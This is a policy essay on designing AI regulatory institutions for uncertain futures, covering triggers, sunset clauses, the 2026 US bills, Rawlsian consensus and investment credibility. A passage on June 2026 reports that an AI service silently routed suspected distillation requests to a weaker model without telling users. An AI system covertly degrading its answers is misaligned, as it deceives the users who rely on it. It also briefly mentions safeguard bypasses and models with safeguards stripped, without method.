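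Combining signals can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose three independent signals are each wrong 20 percent of the time. An institution that changes course only when at least two signals favor it will be wrong about 10 percent of the time. Real signals are less independent, because one strong open-weight release can shorten the lag and raise the best laptop score on the same day.

Averaging over time also reduces false alarms but delays true ones. If incidents jump from 10 to 20 a month, a twelve-month average takes six months to reach 15. A six-month delay might be harmless for the Thames, but it could be as long as the open-weight lag.

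A signal that hovers around its threshold can also cause repeated policy reversals. If a resilience programme starts when x reaches 21 percent and stops whenever x falls to 20, the government may dismiss engineers in spring and try to rehire them in autumn. It can avoid this by setting separate thresholds for starting and stopping, for example by starting at 21 percent and winding down only after x has stayed below 10 percent for a year.

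American unemployment insurance uses a related device. Under a 1970 law, extra weeks of benefits become available in a state when its insured unemployment rate is at least 5 percent and at least 120 percent of the average for the same period in the two previous years. The extra benefits then last at least 13 weeks. After the 2008 recession, unemployment stayed high for so long that states began to fail the comparison with earlier years, and in 2010 Congress let them look back three years instead. A trigger based on recent change in AI incidents could switch off in the same way during a long crisis, because the earlier figures used for comparison would also be high.

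### Automatic rules, discretion, sunset clauses and reviews

Someone also has to decide what happens when a signal crosses its threshold. The main options differ in the default that applies if nobody then makes a decision.

| Method | If nobody decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | The policy changes | The signal may be out of date or someone may game it |
| Regulator's discretion | The policy continues | Officials may delay or give in to lobbying |
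| Sunset clause | The policy ends on a fixed date | A useful policy may lapse |
| Scheduled review | The policy continues until the review changes it | The review may come too late |

Governments already use all four. The EU's training-compute threshold applies automatically, while US officials imposed the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic at their own discretion.

Terrorism insurance provides a long record of sunset clauses. Congress created the federal guarantee for insurers in 2002 to last about three years, and had extended it four times by 2019. The expiry dates made legislators revisit the guarantee but did not make it temporary. One of them also caused the guarantee to lapse for several days at the start of 2015, even though legislators wanted to keep it.

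Sunset clauses have also appeared in AI proposals. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. States would regain their powers after three years unless Congress acted again, so if preemption proved to be a mistake, it would do less lasting damage than the ten-year ban the Senate rejected in 2025.

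Periodic reviews suit slow changes such as sea-level rise. In the five years between reviews of the Thames plan, the sea at the mouth of the estuary might rise by about 2 centimetres at its recent rate. If the length of task that AI models can complete kept doubling every 5.5 months, it would grow by a factor of about 1,900 over the same period. It would grow by a factor of 4.5 even between yearly reviews, so a regulator would probably need to check its thresholds at least twice a year.

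How a signal should trigger a measure depends on the harm the measure could do if nobody stopped it. A patching programme burdens few people, so a signal could release money for it automatically. For anything that restricts developers, a signal could instead require the regulator to act within 30 days or explain publicly why it hasn't. Any restriction would expire after a year unless the legislature renewed it.

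### The late-2026 bills

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

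Those 18 months count as lead time. If open-weight models lag closed models by four months, then by the end of that period they would match closed models that came out 14 months after the law passed. Some steps can happen faster while only a few companies are involved. In early December, for example, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

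Blocking a dangerous open-weight model is useful only before its weights are published, so MONITOR's timing fits open weights best. Its effect would depend on whether the law counted publishing weights as a release, and it still couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing in China. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version of FRONTIER, which based a developer's duties on its size. If the revised bill does the same, a small company could publish a very capable model under lighter rules than a large company selling access to a weaker one.

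SAFE AI would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Responsibility is fairly clear when a provider controls its own service. If someone else has fine-tuned a published model, a court would have to decide whether the original developer was still responsible for its behaviour.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would slow the closed frontier, but it isn't a waiting period before public release.

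The time defenders gained would depend on how open-weight developers make progress. If they rely mainly on copying closed models, a 90-day delay to the next closed model would delay its open-weight equivalent by about as much. If they progress independently, the open-weight model would arrive on its original date, and the delay would only shorten the gap between the two releases. Even in the better case, 60 to 90 days would cover only 2 or 3 of the 12 to 15 months of exposure in the patching example. Four consecutive delays could add up to 8 to 12 months if each new model was strong enough to require one.

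Amodei's wait would also be hard to apply once a model's weights were public, because developers anywhere could start using it to build the next model that same day. For open-weight models, the wait would have to come before the weights were published, perhaps during an API-only period like the 60-day gap suggested earlier.

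## Why people who expect different futures might accept the same institution

Congress could pass any of these bills by a narrow margin and repeal it after the next election. If the regulator took 18 months to build, its staff might spend as long setting it up and winding it down as doing its work. So besides meeting the minimum standards in both futures, an AI regulator has to be legitimate, meaning that people have reason to obey it and keep it even when it decides against them.

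An institution can produce good results and still not be accepted. An agency might keep hospitals running in both futures but decide in secret and allow no appeals. A developer whose model it blocked would then have little reason to comply except fear of a fine, and would have a strong reason to campaign for repeal.

### Three grounds for agreement

The philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked how a democracy can hold together when its citizens disagree about religion and morality. His argument runs roughly as follows:

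1. Free people will go on holding conflicting views about what matters in life.
2. Only an oppressive state could make them all hold the same view.
3. A stable democracy needs the willing support of a substantial majority of its politically active citizens.
4. Its public culture already contains some shared ideas, such as fair cooperation between free and equal people.
5. People can reach the same principles from different starting points.

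Citizens may support the same principles for their main institutions but have different reasons. In Rawls's example, one person supports basic liberties because their faith requires toleration, another because they follow Kant or Mill, and a third because they think the political values behind these liberties normally outweigh any values that conflict with them. All three support the liberties on moral grounds, so they would keep supporting them even if their own group became dominant.

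People who expect different AI futures could support outside testing of powerful models for reasons that don't depend on which future arrives. One may think large companies should answer to the public, another that tests could catch a dangerous model, and a third that courts and ministers need evidence.

But Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and a single agency is much smaller. He also thought that agreeing on principles was useless without agreed rules for weighing evidence, and he wanted citizens to rely on common sense and uncontroversial science. Much of the science of AI risk is still controversial, so the two sides would probably have to agree on the tests before either saw the results.

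A modus vivendi is a truce between parties who would each rather win. It requires only that each side puts its own interests first, that neither can win without heavy losses, and that both know this. Rawls compares it to a treaty between hostile states, which lasts as long as neither gains by breaking it. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough to suppress the other.

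Suppose closed providers and open-weight developers each get 50 from a compromise law. Fighting to replace it costs a side 20, and brings 100 if it wins and nothing if it loses (all the numbers in this section's examples are illustrative). A side whose chance of winning is p will fight when

100p − 20 > 50, so p > 0.7.

The truce holds as long as neither side's chance of winning exceeds 70 percent. If repeal required two votes a year apart and this raised the cost of fighting to 40, the truce would hold up to 90 percent. Even then, it may not last long, because AI markets can tip quickly. But a truce can be a useful start. Rawls traces modern democracy partly to Europe's religious wars and the toleration that followed, and many people now value that toleration for its own sake.

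The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock also assumed that people are self-interested, but added that people choosing a general rule can't predict which later disputes it will govern or which side they will be on. Each person expects to win some of these disputes and lose others, and so prefers a rule that works well on average. Because everyone has to agree to the rule, nobody can use it to give themselves a special privilege.

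Buchanan's standard example is liability for accidents, according to the economics website Econlib. Hardly anyone knows whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly everyone could agree on a fair rule. This uncertainty is real, whereas people behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance" only imagine not knowing their place in society.

### When companies know which future would pay

Buchanan and Tullock's argument applies quite well to a hospital. The hospital can't tell whether an attacker will use an open-weight model against it or a closed provider will cut it off, so it has reason to want protection from both. The argument applies less well to many AI companies, because they have a much better idea of which rules would make them money.

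In July 2026, 25 companies and groups signed an open letter against restricting open weights, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included chipmakers, cloud companies and venture funds. None sold access to a closed frontier model, according to James's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. The signatories also asked the government to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing, which several of them sell.

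The companies missing from the list had interests too. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. But the camps were not fixed. By 3 August, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, though not Anthropic, had joined the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had grown to more than 270 names. OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models, so they have something to lose under either kind of restriction.

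A commercial motive affects how long a company's support will last, though it doesn't make the company's argument wrong. Meta signed the letter, but a few months earlier it had reportedly planned to keep its next model closed. By Rawls's test, a company that would change sides if its business changed has only agreed to a truce, whatever principles it cites.

A company can have reason to reject a neutral law even if it is unsure which future will arrive. Suppose the neutral law would give it 50 in either future, while a law favoring its own products would give it 90 in its preferred future and nothing in the other. It should prefer the favorable law if it thinks its preferred future has more than a 50/90 chance, or about 56 percent. The favorable law may also make that future more likely.

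Buchanan and Tullock recognised this limit and thought their argument had little relevance where people could predict lasting coalitions and one coalition had a clear advantage from the start. A broader objection, published in Econlib (2010), is that most constitutional rules permanently lock in advantages that some groups already have.

Delaying when a rule takes effect might restore some of the uncertainty. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001) notes that when a decision mainly affects distant descendants, people may not know whose interests they would be favouring. AI companies' plans change much faster than that, so a company might accept a fairer rule if it took effect in five years. But five years is too long to wait for protection from a model that could be released in six months. Delay is better suited to lasting arrangements, such as who appoints the regulator's board.

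Uncertainty about one's own position also doesn't settle disagreements about the world. Vanberg and Buchanan (1989), in *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, separate what people want from their theories about how rules will work. People can bargain over conflicting interests, but they need discussion and evidence to resolve conflicting theories. Two hospital directors may want the same protection and still choose different regimes because only one of them expects local models to become dominant.

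Different forecasts can, however, make a bargain easier. Suppose one group thinks the central-service future is 80 percent likely and another thinks the same of the local-model future. A fixed compromise gives each group 60 whatever happens. A conditional law uses the first group's preferred rules in the central-service future and the second group's in the local-model future. Each group gets 90 under its own rules and 40 under the other's, so each expects

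0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80.

Both groups therefore prefer the conditional law to the compromise. But once one future arrives, the group that expected the other is left with 40 and will want to reopen the deal. If the minimum for each group is 50, it will have a good case. So the conditional law needs to guarantee the losing group at least the minimum, even if the winner then gets less than 90.

### What each side fears

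*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues against central control. It says that restricting access to a dangerous model gains only a little time, because other developers soon catch up. The restriction also gives a few companies and officials more power, and takes money and attention away from patching. While the US government was tightening control over advanced models, it also proposed cutting $700 million from its cybersecurity agency's budget.

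Two events in June 2026 showed how providers and governments can use such control. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, if a request looked like distillation, the service sent it to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers objected, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. The next day the White House imposed its export restrictions on Fable and Mythos. There was a security reason, since Amazon had just reported a way around Fable's safeguards. But the government had also recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, and outsiders couldn't tell how much that dispute influenced the decision. The Stimson Center doesn't prove a political motive, and it accepts that a temporary restriction on Mythos may have been right. It worries that the same powers can be used for either security or political purposes.

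Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, goes further in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). He describes a dissident planning a protest with the help of AI. If she uses a closed service, its provider can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. She may also be unable to pay, because closed services generally require a card from a trusted bank. A model on her own laptop avoids these problems. Gladstein argues that a society that allows only supervised AI deprives people of a tool they need to resist a government that uses AI against them.

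Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the personal agents activists need. An activist who uses a larger model on a hosting company's servers has to trust that company. Open weights can also leave power concentrated in chips and model distribution. Gladstein credits Nvidia's chief executive with leading its purchase of Hugging Face, so one company now designs most of the chips and owns a major site for distributing models.

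Countries that rely on foreign AI have a similar fear of being cut off. The Stimson Center warns that governments may turn to Chinese systems if they see that Washington can cut off their access. Downloading Chinese weights protects them against losing a model they already have, but Beijing can still restrict the next one. A ministry in Kenya or Indonesia has no say in either government's decisions. The supplying country could give it a reason to accept a provider regime by promising a notice period and continued service for hospitals, and by letting an outside arbitrator hear complaints.

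Critics of wide release are most afraid of harm that nobody can stop once it starts. According to Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they improve, because nobody can recall them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions with every safeguard deliberately removed, and that the decision to publish rests entirely with the developer. One company can therefore expose everyone to a risk, including people who never use AI and have no say in where it operates. If a published model helped someone start a pandemic, a better law the following year would not undo the deaths.

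The signatories of the industry letter acknowledge that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that defenders need comparable models, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

Concentrated power could be permanent too, because a government with sole control of the strongest AI might use it to prevent its own removal from office. So the fact that weights can't be recalled doesn't settle the dispute, and each side has to argue about how likely the outcome it fears is and how bad it would be.

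Some people with less absolute positions could accept the same institution. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews are ineffective unless the government bans models that fail them, including open-weight ones. Both positions allow for a body that tests models and sometimes rejects them. Their supporters would disagree about how strong the evidence for rejection must be, but both sides might tolerate a short delay in a model's publication while testers gather more evidence.

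### Is oversight by elected bodies enough?

A body with veto power needs supervision. Winter and Bullock would give this job to Congress and the White House in the United States, and to parliament in the EU. They recognise that the speed they want can weaken democracy. An agency can change a rule faster by skipping public consultation, but the public then loses a chance to object. The US Supreme Court has also limited how much rule-making Congress can hand over to agencies.

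Their main reply is that an unprepared government may behave less democratically than a prepared one. In a sudden emergency, an unprepared government might take over AI development in a secret effort like the Manhattan Project. A government that already has experts and good information has other options and more time to debate them. This is a sensible argument for hiring and testing, but it doesn't show who would stop a well-prepared government from misusing what it had built.

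In Winter and Bullock's own example, the US Department of War appeared to them to be punishing Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation by abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. White House oversight offers little protection when the administration itself is abusing its powers. Congress can hold hearings, but it passes few laws and may be unable to reverse a decision before the company has lost its customers. An elected majority may also be willing to let a minority lose its privacy, and foreign users can't vote for anyone involved.

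One proposal is that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and should test for this before buying them. That would help if officials used the version that was tested. But officials could remove the refusals from an open-weight model after the test, so inspectors would need to check the copies in use.

Elected oversight is therefore necessary but not enough. Companies and users also need courts that can suspend an unlawful order within days. The agency should have to publish its reasons, except for details that would help an attacker.

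The legislature can also vary how much agreement it requires. Buchanan and Tullock argued that requiring more people to consent makes a decision less likely to harm those left out, but makes bargaining take longer. They expected people to want larger majorities where the government could take away valuable rights.

On that reasoning, a simple majority could fund patching, while a permanent restriction on publishing weights would need two-thirds. But if a developer is free to publish in the meantime, a minority of legislators could block the restriction and so allow an irreversible release. A simple majority could be enough to pause publication for a few months, with two-thirds needed to make the restriction permanent.

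### Freedom to switch and promises to stay

A regulator that can change course easily may scare off the investment it needs in either future. Suppose that, under a hybrid regime, a closed provider is considering a monitoring system and a start-up is considering security tools for local models. Each project costs 100. It returns 130 if the regulator keeps supporting that kind of product and 40 if it stops. When the chance of losing support is q, the project is worthwhile if

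130(1 − q) + 40q > 100, so q < 1/3.

If both companies put q at 40 percent, neither invests, and the country gets neither good monitoring nor good local tools.

A binding promise would reduce q to zero. But a regulator that had promised to keep a provider regime for 20 years would have to keep it even if local models became dominant. California's legislators faced a similar choice over SB 1047's fixed $100 million threshold.

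| Remedy | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Investors recover part of their loss after a switch | Taxpayers may pay for bad bets, and the bill can deter a necessary switch |
| Published switching rules | Companies can predict most changes | No rule covers every future, such as one in which the best models stay internal |
| Limited emergency powers | The regulator can act within days | Officials may keep renewing them or use them against critics |
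| Independent review | Someone outside the agency checks its reasons | Reviewers may be slow, and each side will want to appoint them |

Compensation can be modest. At a q of 40 percent, each project has an expected return of 94, so a payment of just over 15 after a switch would make it worthwhile. Covering the entire loss of 90 would leave a company with no reason to consider whether anyone will still need its product. Large payments can also keep an old system in place, as they did with Britain's coal wagons. It would be fairer to compensate companies only for equipment the regulator made them buy, and let them bear the risk of investments they chose to make.

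A published rule may be cheaper still. Suppose 25 points of that 40 percent reflect a real chance that the market will change, and the other 15 reflect fear of arbitrary politics. If companies trusted the rule enough to lose that fear, q would fall to 25 percent, the expected return would rise to 107.5, and both would invest without any payment. They would trust the rule more if an independent panel, rather than the agency, decided whether the conditions for a switch had been met.

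The regulator will still need emergency powers for events the rules don't cover. A 14-day limit, extendable only with approval from a court or the legislature, would have been long enough for the halt in June. An independent panel reviewing the evidence during those two weeks could also have addressed the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic. The panel would need members from both camps, fixed terms, and access to the same confidential test results as the agency.

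### When one side's minimum excludes the other's

These remedies make compromise safer, but they can't make it possible when the two sides' minimum demands are incompatible. An activist might insist that everyone be able to download, without asking permission, a model good enough to help them resist a modern surveillance state. Her opponent might insist that nobody publish a model that could help a stranger kill thousands of people. If the weakest model that meets her demand could also provide that help, no decision about publishing it can satisfy them both. Giving it only to approved dissidents would satisfy neither, because people would still need permission and any recipient could leak the weights.

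Whether they can agree depends partly on facts that change. On a single scale of capability, the activist might need at least 50 and her opponent might accept anything up to 60. A rule that allows publication up to 55 would satisfy them both. But the activist's need grows as governments get better AI. If it rises by 10 points a year, while better patching and disease control raise her opponent's limit by 5, no rule will satisfy them both after two years.

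Measuring capability on a single scale exaggerates the conflict, since organising a protest takes different skills from designing a virus. Developers may learn to publish models that are good at the first and bad at the second, which would make the two minimums compatible again. Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that making such models is difficult.

The conflict can't be resolved this way if either person's demand is a matter of principle. Someone who believes people have a right to publish any model, however dangerous, will reject every institution that can block publication, while someone who believes no private person should ever hold a powerful model will reject every institution that lacks that power. Rawls accepted that an overlapping consensus is often impossible until people's firmly held beliefs change. Letting the two sides live under different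 laws wouldn't work either, because weights published in the permissive country will reach the strict one within minutes.
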